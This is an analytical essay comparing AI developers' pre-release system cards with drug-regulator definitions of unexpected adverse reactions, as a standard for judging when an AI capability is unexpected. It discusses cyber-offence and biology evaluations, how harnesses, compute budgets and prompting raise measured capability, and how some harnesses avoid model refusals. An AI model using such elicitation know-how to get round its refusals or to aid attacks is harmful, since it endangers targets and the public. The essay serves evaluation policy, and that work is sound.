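# Pre-release capability reports as the standard for calling an AI capability unexpected

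## What developers publish before a release, and why it matters later

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes around the release of a model. It describes the model's capabilities, how the developer tested it, the risks it may pose and its safeguards. Some companies call it a "model card" or "model report", and Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use all three terms interchangeably in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Developers write these documents for the release, but readers consult them long afterwards. If someone finds that a model can do more than anyone had reported, the card is the natural place to check what the developer had expected. It may be poor evidence of those expectations, though, because it mostly describes tests and contains only occasional forecasts.

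The *GPT-5 System Card*, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2025, reports tests of the model's main reasoning version on five "cyber range" exercises. In these exercises, the model has to plan and carry out an attack on an emulated computer network, for example by extracting credentials from a badly written web server and using them to open a path to another machine. OpenAI ran thirty trials of each exercise, and the model solved none of the five without hints. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 series fell short of "High" cyber capability, the level at which its safety framework requires extra safeguards before release.

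Four months later, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reported on a contest between AI agents and ten penetration testers, professionals whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Participants attacked a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines and earned points for the difficulty and severity of the weaknesses they found. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals.

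It is hard to say whether that ability was unexpected or OpenAI had merely not stated it, because the two tests are so different. A model solves a cyber range exercise only if it completes the whole attack, whereas the university test gave credit for each separate weakness, and only 55% of GPT-5's eleven submissions were valid. GPT-5 also did this well only when run in ARTEMIS, software that the research team had built for such work. The ARTEMIS entry that came second overall used a mixture of other models. OpenAI had also cautioned, in the card's section on capture-the-flag challenges (puzzles in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden string), that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability".

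Eight days later, on 15 August, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported results from XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing. Its system's pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% with a combination of Anthropic and Google models to 79% with GPT-5. These are a vendor's figures from a private test. De Moor and Ziegler said they did not dispute OpenAI's assessment, and they quoted the caveat about lower bounds as a description of what they had just done.

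### What a system card contains

Most of the GPT-5 card consists of test scores, which mean little unless the reader knows how they were calculated. OpenAI ran the model sixteen times on each capture-the-flag challenge and reported "pass@12", which counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve attempts. For software engineering, it reported "pass@1", the success rate on a single attempt.

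To put the models' biology scores in context, OpenAI had human experts take some of the same tests. Twelve scientists with doctorates tried to find the errors in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for the models. Every model beat the median expert's 22.1% on one set of virology questions, but all of them scored below the median expert's 42% on an open-ended protocol test.

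The developer uses such results to argue for a threshold claim, a statement that the model has or has not reached a capability level defined in the developer's own safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research nonprofit that also tests models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies that companies had published. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the large developers, describes several ways to get from a score to a threshold claim. A company may compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough, test for a particular skill that experts think novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, or have people attempt a simulated version of the harmful project with and without the model. OpenAI's cyber section relied a good deal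 on comparison, reporting that GPT-5 performed about as well as its predecessor, o3. Comparison takes little work, but it carries over whatever the earlier tests missed.

A threshold claim may be a precaution rather than a finding about ability. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry while writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of High.

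The card also summarises the work of four outside evaluators. Pattern Labs, a security firm, found that the model solved 17 of 18 easy cyber challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and would not enable the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Of everything in the card, this conclusion fits least well with the result from the university network. METR tested the model's ability to act autonomously, judged that ability far from dangerous, and added that this would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR had also asked OpenAI for background assurances, one of which was that OpenAI knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. That assurance is more useful than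 most of the scores to anyone who later wants to establish what the company knew at release.

Cards also describe safeguards, which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for those requests, and acting against accounts that make them. The GPT-5 card's account of its safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI left out details that might help an attacker. Even a long card therefore omits some of what its developer knows.

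These reports began as model cards, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) proposed as "short documents" to go with trained models. The cards would give benchmark results separately for groups defined by race, sex, age or skin type, so that people would not use a model where it worked badly. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections in that proposal, whose two worked examples were a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. The system card that OpenAI issued with GPT-4 in March 2023 dealt mainly with misuse and dangerous capabilities. That September, companies began to publish frontier safety policies, which gave later cards thresholds to report against. The capabilities claimed in the cards have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the company's first general-purpose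 model with safeguards for High cyber capability. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, puts that model at "Critical", the level above High.

### Capability, propensity and the reach of a test

Capability is what a model can do under some conditions of prompting, tools and computing budget. Propensity is how often it does something in ordinary use. The GPT-5 card describes biological tasks that SecureBio, another outside evaluator, gave to two versions of the model. The version with safeguards refused every prompt in the agent tests. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI prepares for testing without the usual refusals, scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of the same tasks. A tester with access only to the safeguarded version would have recorded a zero, which would have reflected the model's propensity rather than its capability. Conversely, a later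 report that a model has done something alarming may show only that it does so more often than people thought, when nobody had doubted that it could.

A harness is the software around a model in a test, which gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Lin and colleagues got results from GPT-5 on the university network in three harnesses. In ARTEMIS, which divides the work among many copies of the model and runs for hours, GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals. In Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, it beat two and stopped in under twenty minutes. In CyAgent, a simpler research harness, it finished behind all ten. But on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the team attributed to chance. A developer who compared those two harnesses only on the puzzles would conclude that the choice hardly mattered.

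Harnesses can also change whether a model refuses. Two more harnesses, Claude Code and MAPTA, found nothing because the models running in them refused the task, though the same models did not refuse in ARTEMIS. The Frontier Model Forum lists distinguishing safety refusals from real capability limits as one condition of a reliable comparison.

Choosing a harness is one part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Other parts include better prompts, further training and more computing time. In seven of the twelve policies METR surveyed, developers say they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. Readers mostly have to trust that developers make this effort. Reed and colleagues reviewed the chemical and biological tests in three of the most detailed cards of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none gave full details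 of elicitation.

A test result is normally a lower bound on ability. One success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may mean either that it cannot or that the tester stopped too early, picked the wrong tools or ran too few trials. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed all sixteen of its attempts at a simple cyber range exercise when OpenAI first tested it. In the retest for the GPT-5 card, it succeeded once in thirty attempts, which OpenAI attributed to the larger number of trials. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since a system that succeeds one time in thirty on average will fail sixteen times in a row with probability (29/30)^16, or about 58%.

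Computing budget matters at least as much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On several benchmarks, including in cybersecurity, scores kept rising well past the usual budget. Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, so a developer who keeps the same small budget from one release to the next may understate each model's capability by more than the last. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of these researchers work, reports that models solved some of its narrow cyber tasks, about 8%, only with ten million tokens or more. Even a large budget may not be enough to measure a model's best performance. When AISI gave Anthropic's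 Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, performance was still rising at the limit.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better on the cyber ranges than the larger model, probably because the larger model's runs were typically shorter. The larger model seems to have stopped too soon rather than lacked skill.

The format of a test can also hide ability. OpenAI's card for o3 reported that it and the older o1 both scored 59% on a single-answer multiple-choice virology test. Reed and colleagues point out that when the test's makers later asked both models to identify every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have had too little range to show the difference between them.

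A pre-release score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do, but it can also be too high. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have found the answers online. OpenAI blocked certain websites and reviewed suspicious runs by hand for that reason. A pass@12 score counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so it overstates the reliability of a model that succeeds only occasionally. Even when a score is a lower bound on performance in the test, the model may do worse outside it. After Mythos Preview completed one cyber range, AISI limited its claim about the model to small, weakly defended and vulnerable targets.

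### Three meanings of "unexpected"

A capability could be called unexpected simply because the card does not mention it. Anyone can check this by reading the card, and GPT-5's performance against the professionals qualifies. But this test is too broad. No card can list everything a model can do, so nearly every later discovery would count, including trivial ones.

Under a more demanding meaning, a capability is unexpected only if someone who believed everything in the card would have thought it improbable. The GPT-5 case is unclear by this test. A reader who saw only the zero on the cyber ranges would have thought it unlikely that the model could beat half the professionals. A reader who also saw the caveat could not have judged how likely this was, because OpenAI wrote that better elicitation could raise performance "substantially" without giving a number or probability. Pattern Labs' judgement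 would have made the capability seem less likely again, though that judgement depends on which vulnerabilities count as operationally relevant. The problem is general. Reed and colleagues searched the three cards they studied for concrete conditions under which the developer would accept that a conclusion about capability was false, and found none.

A capability may also be unexpected in the sense that it surprised informed people, but a card is weak evidence of what specialists believed. De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they had "hardly believed" their first results with GPT-5. Their surprise is some evidence because they build such systems, but it is weaker evidence because they also sell them. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, built ARTEMIS to get more out of existing models, so they presumably thought those models could do more.

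A capability can be unexpected given the developer's pre-release report without surprising people in the field. A reader of the o3 card would have expected o3 to tie with o1 in virology. The newer model turned out to be better, but that is unlikely to have surprised anyone in the field.

### What turns on the label

If GPT-5 can do more than OpenAI measured, OpenAI has reason to ask again whether the model belongs below High, whether or not anyone was surprised. The label "unexpected" helps in deciding how much of the risk assessment to reopen. The developer may need to rescore the model if the card's caveats had allowed for the result, but if the card's reasoning had ruled it out, the developer needs new reasoning and should probably recheck other models it cleared in the same way.

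Trust in the developer's tests also depends more on how unlikely its report made a later result seem than on whether the report failed to mention it. If outsiders with ordinary tools overturn a low score within days, readers should assume that the next low score from the same company is also too low. XBOW's result is weaker evidence against OpenAI's tests because it came from a specialised platform that few others had.

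Checking whether a document states something is a crude test, but it is useful for reporting because an official can apply it without deciding what anyone believed. Drug regulators have built a reporting system on this test, and AI law has begun to require some of the documents that a similar system would need. A court hearing a claim for damages may instead have to ask what a producer could have discovered when it put the product on the market. In that case, a system card is one piece of evidence among several, and the absence of a capability from the card does not show that nobody could have found it.

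## How drug regulators define an unexpected event by a document

In US drug trials, a side effect is unexpected if the investigator brochure did not list it. The company running the trial, called the sponsor, uses this document to tell the trial's doctors what it knows about the drug. This rule is in *IND safety reporting*, section 312.32 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its present wording dates from 2010. Applying the definition does not require finding out whether the sponsor or anyone else was surprised.

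The definition helps determine which side effects a sponsor must report quickly. The sponsor must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and every doctor it supplies with the drug for trials, of any reaction that is both serious and unexpected if there is some evidence that the drug caused it. "Serious" covers death, danger to life, a stay in hospital, lasting disability, birth defects, and events that may need treatment to prevent one of these. The sponsor must send the report within 15 days of deciding that a reaction qualifies. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must tell the FDA within 7 days of first receiving the information.

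When the FDA announced new guidance for sponsors in the Federal Register (2025), it explained that concentrating on reactions that are both serious and unexpected lets everyone involved focus on important safety issues. The guidance keeps the old definition, according to the passage that RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes from it. A sponsor can report a reaction without accepting that the drug caused it.

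### Why a related entry is not enough

Suppose a brochure mentions raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, and a patient then develops hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. All three involve the liver, but the necrosis is unexpected because it is more severe than anything in the brochure.

A reaction can also be unexpected because it is more specific than the reactions listed in the brochure. If the brochure lists only cerebral vascular accidents (strokes), then cerebral vasculitis (inflammation of the brain's blood vessels) and cerebral thromboembolism (a clot that travels to the brain and blocks a vessel) are both unexpected. The regulation gives these examples with little explanation, but the detail matters because a doctor who knows only that a drug can cause strokes does not know whether to watch for clots or inflammation, which need different treatment.

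A general warning in the brochure does not make a reaction expected either. If the brochure says only that the reaction occurs with other drugs of the same class, or that the drug's pharmacology makes it likely, the reaction remains unexpected until the brochure mentions it as occurring with that particular drug. A pharmacologist might have confidently predicted the first case, so an "unexpected" reaction need not be surprising. This makes sense for a reporting rule, because otherwise a sponsor could list every reaction ever seen with similar drugs and seldom have to send an urgent report. The first case is also useful to someone who predicted it, because it replaces a guess about the drug with an observation.

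Even when the brochure or trial protocol lists a serious reaction, the sponsor must report any clinically important increase over the listed rate. The sponsor must also report findings from animal tests or other studies that suggest a significant risk to people, whether or not the brochure mentions the risk.

### Europe's list of expected reactions

EU law requires a list, the Reference Safety Information, for deciding which serious reactions are expected. For an unapproved drug, the list is a clearly marked section of the investigator's brochure. For an approved drug used as approved, it is the side-effects section of the official product information. The governing rule is in an annex to *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Clinical Trials Regulation. Whether a reaction is expected depends on "events previously observed with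 the active substance", not on what one might anticipate from its pharmacology.

The European Commission's *Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 Questions & Answers* (2025), which is not legally binding, describes which reactions may go on the list of expected reactions. The sponsor should normally have seen the reaction more than once and have reasonable evidence that the drug caused it. A reaction seen once qualifies only if a causal link is very plausible and the sponsor gives a robust medical justification. Reactions seen only with similar drugs do not qualify.

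The Commission also rejects broad terms such as "Infections" and "Arrhythmia". Sponsors must use specific terms from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary for regulators and drug companies. A drug that suppresses the immune system may well lead to infections, but only the types of infection that the sponsor has observed count as expected. The Commission's examples show how fine the distinctions can be:

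| The list contains | A patient develops | Why it is unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Septic shock | More severe |
| Hypertension | Hypertensive crisis | More severe |
| A temporary rise in liver test results | A rise lasting several months | More severe |
| Acute renal failure | Interstitial nephritis | More specific |
| Exfoliative dermatitis | Stevens-Johnson syndrome | More severe and more specific |

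If the list contains pneumonia, it also covers pneumonia in the upper lobe of the right lung, which the Commission treats as the same medical phenomenon. However, listing one form of rash does not cover other forms.

Each entry also needs a frequency. In the Commission's sample table, 33 of 328 patients (about 10%) had myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. If the sponsor's later analysis finds a higher frequency, myocarditis becomes unexpected even though it is on the list. A sponsor cannot avoid this by writing that the frequency is unknown. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, explains in *Reference Safety Information (RSI) for Clinical Trials* (2021) that without a frequency, nobody can tell whether a new report represents an increase.

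Deaths follow a stricter rule. The Commission generally holds that sponsors should not expect a trial drug to cause fatal reactions, so a fatal reaction is usually unexpected even if the drug has killed patients before. The exception is an approved drug whose official product information clearly lists that fatal reaction. The rule has little to do with prediction, since regulators still want to hear about a death within days when several similar deaths might have led everyone to expect it.

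### Dates, approvals and mistakes

The sponsor must judge whether a reaction was expected using the version of the list in force when the reaction occurred. Suppose a patient falls ill in March, the sponsor adds the reaction to its list in April, and the doctor's report arrives in May. The reaction is still unexpected, and follow-up reports must also use the March version.

Sponsors also need approval before they use a changed list. The Commission strongly recommends an annual update, timed to the sponsor's yearly safety report, and does not want several updates in one reporting period. Adding a reaction to the list can save a sponsor urgent reports, but the sponsor must justify the addition, provide a new statement of the drug's benefits and risks, and have adequate measures to reduce the risk in the trial.

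The sponsor can add urgent safety information elsewhere in the brochure at any time, without waiting for the annual update. This separation is probably the cleverest part of the European system because it lets doctors receive every warning that might help them, including warnings based on pharmacology or similar drugs, without changing which reactions count as expected.

The rules are simple enough that software can apply some of them. The MHRA writes that deciding whether a reaction is expected "is not a medical decision", since a computer can compare its MedDRA term with those on the list. The sponsor makes the medical judgement earlier, when it decides what to list. Even so, between January 2019 and February 2021, MHRA inspectors made critical findings about these lists at eight organisations. Some sponsors used the version in force when a report arrived instead of the one in force when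 the patient fell ill. Others used new lists before regulators had approved them. Some relied on software that matched the name of a reaction but ignored its severity, so it labelled deaths as expected. Inspectors found cases that had gone unreported because of these errors.

### What drug companies objected to

EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, set out its complaints in *Position Paper on Reference Safety Information* (2016). Of the 16 members that replied to its survey, 14 had received comments from regulators on their lists. National regulators disagreed, so one could accept a list that another rejected for the same trial. Rejections delayed trials. They also prevented the sponsor from issuing its updated brochure in the EU, so patients there could learn of a new risk later than patients elsewhere.

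EFPIA's complaint about inconsistency was reasonable, though it is an industry body with an interest in lighter rules and 16 companies is a small sample. Joint guidance from national regulators, the Clinical Trial Facilitation Group's *Question and Answers to the Safety in Clinical Trials* (2013), called for a list of all observed reactions, serious or not, and allowed the list to include a reaction seen only once, depending on the case. By 2016, regulators had told 14 of EFPIA's respondents to keep single cases off the list. EFPIA argued that one very well documented case can be convincing, for example if the reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they resume it. The Commission's current guidance allows such exceptions but makes them hard to obtain.

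EFPIA's objection to grading severity is harder to answer. One patient may call a headache severe and another mild, so a list that summarises many patients cannot give each reaction a single grade. The Commission no longer requires grades on the list, but a more severe form of a listed reaction is still unexpected. Someone therefore has to judge severity case by case, so the comparison is less mechanical than the MHRA describes.

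EFPIA and the Commission also disagreed about how to measure frequency. EFPIA wanted to count every occurrence of an event, whether or not anyone suspected the drug, because judgements about cause vary and counting only suspected reactions gives too low a figure. The Commission's guidance includes only serious events that the investigator or sponsor considers related to the drug. EFPIA's concern about those judgements is reasonable, but including unrelated events raises the baseline. If sponsors then compare only suspected reactions with that baseline, they may miss a real increase.

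### Medical devices and unusual increases

The EU's rules for medical devices rely more on numbers. Article 87 of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, except for expected side effects. To use this exception, a manufacturer must have clearly documented the side effect in the product information and quantified it in the technical documentation, and must monitor it for trends under Article 88.

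Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of these side effects, or of non-serious incidents. The increase must matter for the balance of benefits and risks, and it must have led, or be able to lead, to unacceptable risks. The manufacturer measures the increase against the frequency or severity it had documented as foreseeable over a given period. It must specify its statistical method and the observation period beforehand, in its plan for monitoring the device after sale.

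Suppose a manufacturer has documented that 1% of patients with an implant develop a certain infection. Among 1,000 patients, it should expect about 10 cases. If the true rate is still 1%, the chance of seeing 14 or more is about 13%, so 14 cases would be weak evidence of a change. The chance of seeing 18 or more is about 1.4%, so 18 cases would be a significant increase under the common 5% standard.

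The weakness is that the manufacturer supplies the starting figure. If it had documented a rate of 2%, it would have expected 20 cases, and 18 would have looked normal. A high figure makes the device look worse to buyers and regulators, which discourages exaggeration, but it also allows more bad results before anyone has to report a trend.

### Do producers list too much?

Any rule that treats listed events as expected gives producers a reason to list more of them. For drugs already on sale in the United States, the reference document is the label, and the manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious reaction that the label does not list. A longer label therefore means fewer urgent reports. It may also protect the manufacturer from lawsuits over a missing warning.

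Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) measured the length of these lists in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*. They used software to extract side effects from more than 5,600 US drug labels and found an average of about 70 per label, with 525 on the longest. A doctor could hardly use a list that long to decide what to watch for. But the counts do not show how many entries are unjustified, since a widely used drug may have a long label simply because many people have taken it and reported problems. They also do not show whether a manufacturer added an entry to avoid reports, to avoid lawsuits or out of caution.

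Regulators try to keep weak entries out. FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), a draft of guidance that the agency later finalised, notes that the adverse reactions on a US label should include only events that there is some basis to believe the drug caused. The European limits on trial lists are stricter. Regulators presumably reject vague terms, single cases and unknown frequencies because sponsors have tried to list them.

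### What would carry over to AI

The rule about general warnings applies most directly to capability reports. OpenAI cautioned that GPT-5's capture-the-flag results were probably lower bounds, but it did not say which tasks the model might do better at than the tests showed. This caution resembles a warning about a class of drugs. Under a rule like the one for drug trials, GPT-5's result against the professional penetration testers would be unexpected despite the caution. Similarly, OpenAI's precautionary decision to treat the model as High in biology and chemistry would not make any particular biological ability expected.

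Severity also has a fairly natural equivalent in AI capabilities. GPT-5 solved none of Pattern Labs' hard cyber challenges. If someone later got it to solve them, that would be like finding liver necrosis when the brochure had listed only hepatitis.

AI developers could also borrow the practice of keeping warnings separate from the list of expected events. A developer has good reason to warn that a model may be able to do more than its tests showed, and a reporting rule should not discourage such warnings. The developer could keep them in the system card and add a short, dated list of the abilities it expects the model to have. Only the list would determine whether a later finding was unexpected, and adding an ability afterwards would not make an earlier finding expected. The developer would still have an incentive to pad the list, so someone would have to reject entries such as "may assist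 with cyber operations", much as European regulators reject "Infections".

The device rule suits propensity better than capability. A developer can measure how often a model does something in ordinary use, publish the rate, and check later whether it has risen significantly. A success rate on a difficult task is less stable because it depends heavily on how hard the tester tries.

Other parts of the system would transfer less well to AI. European regulators count a reaction as unexpected if the sponsor has not yet observed it, even if the sponsor predicted it. This makes sense for collecting reports of harm, but it would be a poor test of whether a new AI capability was surprising, because a developer that correctly forecast the capability from earlier models would get the same result as one that had no idea. An AI reporting rule would also need some equivalent of the "serious" threshold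 for drug reactions, or developers would have to report every new capability that users discovered, however minor.

AI developers have no equivalent of MedDRA. The dictionary arranges its terms in levels, and *Clinical trials for medicines*, the UK government's guidance for rules in force since April 2026, says that the name of an organ system alone is too general for deciding whether a reaction was expected. "Cyber capability" is about as general, but AI developers have no agreed set of narrower terms. GPT-5's success on the university network could be a stronger form of an ability that OpenAI had tested, or a different ability. Without a shared vocabulary, the developer and the person who made the discovery can each choose the description that suits them.

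The other difficulty is that a drug is a much more stable product than an AI model. The substance normally stays the same throughout a trial, and the protocol specifies the dose. A model's performance varies with its harness, tools and computing budget, which other people can change after release. Drug regulators deal with some variation of this kind. The European Parliament and Council extended the reporting duty to uses outside the trial protocol, including misuse. The European Commission wants separate lists of expected reactions for different diseases or age groups if those reactions differ, and it does not let sponsors assume that young children will react as adults do. A developer could likewise publish separate lists for different harnesses and budgets. But a sponsor chooses the patients for its trial in advance, whereas an AI developer cannot do pre-release tests on harnesses that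 are built later.

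## What a system card claims, and what would contradict it

A system card mixes measurements, judgements, decisions and warnings, whereas a drug company's list of expected reactions contains only one kind of entry. A later discovery may contradict one of the card's entries but not the others, even if they all concern the same ability.

Most of the examples here come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026). The phrase "cannot rule out" comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), a post about Astra. "On the cusp" comes from OpenAI's system card for o3 (April 2025).

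| Kind of statement | Example | What would contradict it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | Astra on virology questions: "scoring 55.78%" | Proof that the developer ran or scored the test wrongly | A different score from a different set-up |
| Lower bound | Astra: "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities" | Evidence that the original scores were too high | Any higher score |
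| Threshold claim | Astra in AI self-improvement: "does not reach our High threshold" | A demonstration that Astra meets the definition of High | A better score that still falls short of the definition |
| Near a threshold | o3 and related models: "on the cusp" of helping novices create biological threats | Proof that the models could already do so, or were still far from it | A later model crossing the threshold |
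| "Cannot rule out" | Astra: "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" | Proof that the developer already had evidence that ruled it out | A finding that Astra is Critical, or that it is not |
| Precautionary classification | Astra in biology: "precautionarily treated as High" | Proof that the developer did not treat it that way | A finding that Astra is High, or that it is not |
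| Silence | Opus 5: Anthropic "did not conduct dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming" | Proof that the tests took place (if the card admits no gap, nothing) | Any discovery about the untested ability |

### Scores and lower bounds

A measured score records what happened in one test. Astra picked out every true statement and no false ones in 55.78% of the 322 SecureBio virology questions OpenAI gave it. That figure would still be correct if someone else got 70% with better prompts. It would be wrong only if OpenAI had made a mistake, as it did with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. OpenAI misconfigured that test and corrected Astra's scores on 22 September.

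One card can also contain several correct scores for the same questions. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions, so the card includes a second virology score, 63.11%, that counts every refusal as a success. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra, left out the questions the model refused, and got 57.8%. Anyone who later claims to have beaten "Astra's virology score" therefore needs to specify which score they mean.

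How refusals are scored can decide whether a model passes a threshold. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 correct answers. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes raises this to 90%, or 54. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 80%, or 48, so Astra passes if it knew the answers to at least 10 of the 16 questions it declined to answer fully. OpenAI calls such adjusted scores a "conservative upper bound on performance". The bound can only apply to that run, because better prompts might also have corrected some of Astra's wrong answers.

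A higher score cannot contradict a lower bound. Let *s* be the score the developer measured and *c* the highest score anyone could get from the model under any conditions. The lower bound is the claim that *c* ≥ *s*. If a later tester gets a higher score *t*, then *c* ≥ *t* > *s*, so the claim is true. This holds even if the developer measured 5% and the later tester 95%.

A lower bound can be false if the original score was too high. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. If Astra did much worse on similar vulnerabilities it had never seen, 100% would not be a lower bound on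 its skill with new ones. OpenAI also tested Astra on vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. It reported that Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

If a developer reports only a lower bound on a model's capability, later results can show that the developer exaggerated, but never that it underestimated the model. When people call a capability unexpected, the question is usually whether the developer underestimated it. To turn the lower bound into an expectation, the developer would also have to say how much higher it thinks other testers could score.

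### Threshold claims

A claim that a model is below a threshold is easier to contradict, since one clear demonstration that the model exceeds it may be enough. How easy depends largely on whether outsiders can tell where the threshold is.

Part of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is not High in AI self-improvement is a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's own research experiments. Experienced researchers had taken hours or days to fix each one. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold for High, but does not give the threshold in its discussion of the result. If a better harness raised the score to 36 of the 41, a reader could not tell whether Astra had crossed the threshold. Outsiders also could not easily run the test, because the bugs are internal to OpenAI.

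OpenAI's claim that Astra is not Critical in biology is easier to check. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI ran four tests and published a threshold for each. For example, one test asked Astra to predict which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, and it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If someone got Astra to score 0.61 on this test, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model scores below all four thresholds. But Astra might still not be Critical, because the test is only a proxy for designing a dangerous virus. OpenAI also describes the thresholds as preliminary, so it could change them.

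A later finding can also remove the reasons for a threshold claim without showing it to be false. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. Opus 5 scored about as well on automated tests as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers stronger in this area, so Anthropic relied partly on a small experiment. It asked each model to run a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second, because it repeatedly got stuck checking its own work.

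Suppose a user found a prompt that stopped the excessive checking and got all 30 designs from Opus 5. It would be fair to call the result unexpected, because Anthropic had treated the checking as a real limit on the model. Opus 5 could still be below CB-2, so a useful record would include the developer's reasons as well as its conclusion.

Later failures do little to contradict a developer's claim that a model *has* reached a threshold. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, partly because the model had broken into a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel without expert guidance. The browser attack took 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections and another 12 against the official release. When Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened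 target. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, although one could object that part of OpenAI's definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the browser and kernel are only two.

Some threshold claims rest on comparisons with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong essay, points out that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological evaluations. This contradicts Anthropic's conclusion if "frontier" means the best performance on each task, but not if it means overall ability. The second reading seems more natural, but it is hard to test because Anthropic does not specify how many exceptions would contradict the claim.

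The essay also criticises Anthropic for rewriting the CB-2 threshold. The old version concerned whether a model could help people make and use such weapons. To cross the new one, a model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the essay argues that it made the threshold harder to cross. This seems right, because a model that gave substantial help without replacing a specialist could cross the old threshold but not the new one. Two cards could therefore both contain the words "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" and make different claims.

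### "On the cusp", "cannot rule out" and precaution

In the o3 system card, OpenAI wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". This implies that the models could not yet give that help but soon would be able to. A well-run trial in which o3 gave novices that help would contradict the claim that the models could not yet do so. The prediction that they soon would has no date, so a long wait would make it less plausible without clearly refuting it. It is also unclear what would confirm the prediction. Less than four months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology, but only as a precaution, so this did not establish that its models could meaningfully help novices.

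A statement that a developer "cannot rule out" a capability is even harder to contradict, because it describes the developer's evidence rather than the model. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and on 3 September it announced that Astra had reached that level. The August statement was true, and would still have been true if further tests had put Astra clearly below Critical. To show that it was false, someone would need evidence that OpenAI could already have ruled the capability out.

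The phrase can still be informative. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical, so readers could tell that something had changed. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security requirements, which suggests it took the possibility seriously, so it would be odd to say it had not expected that Astra might be Critical. But readers could not tell whether the company thought the chance was 10% or 90%. If a developer said of every new model that it could not rule out Critical capability, it would never be wrong, and readers would learn nothing.

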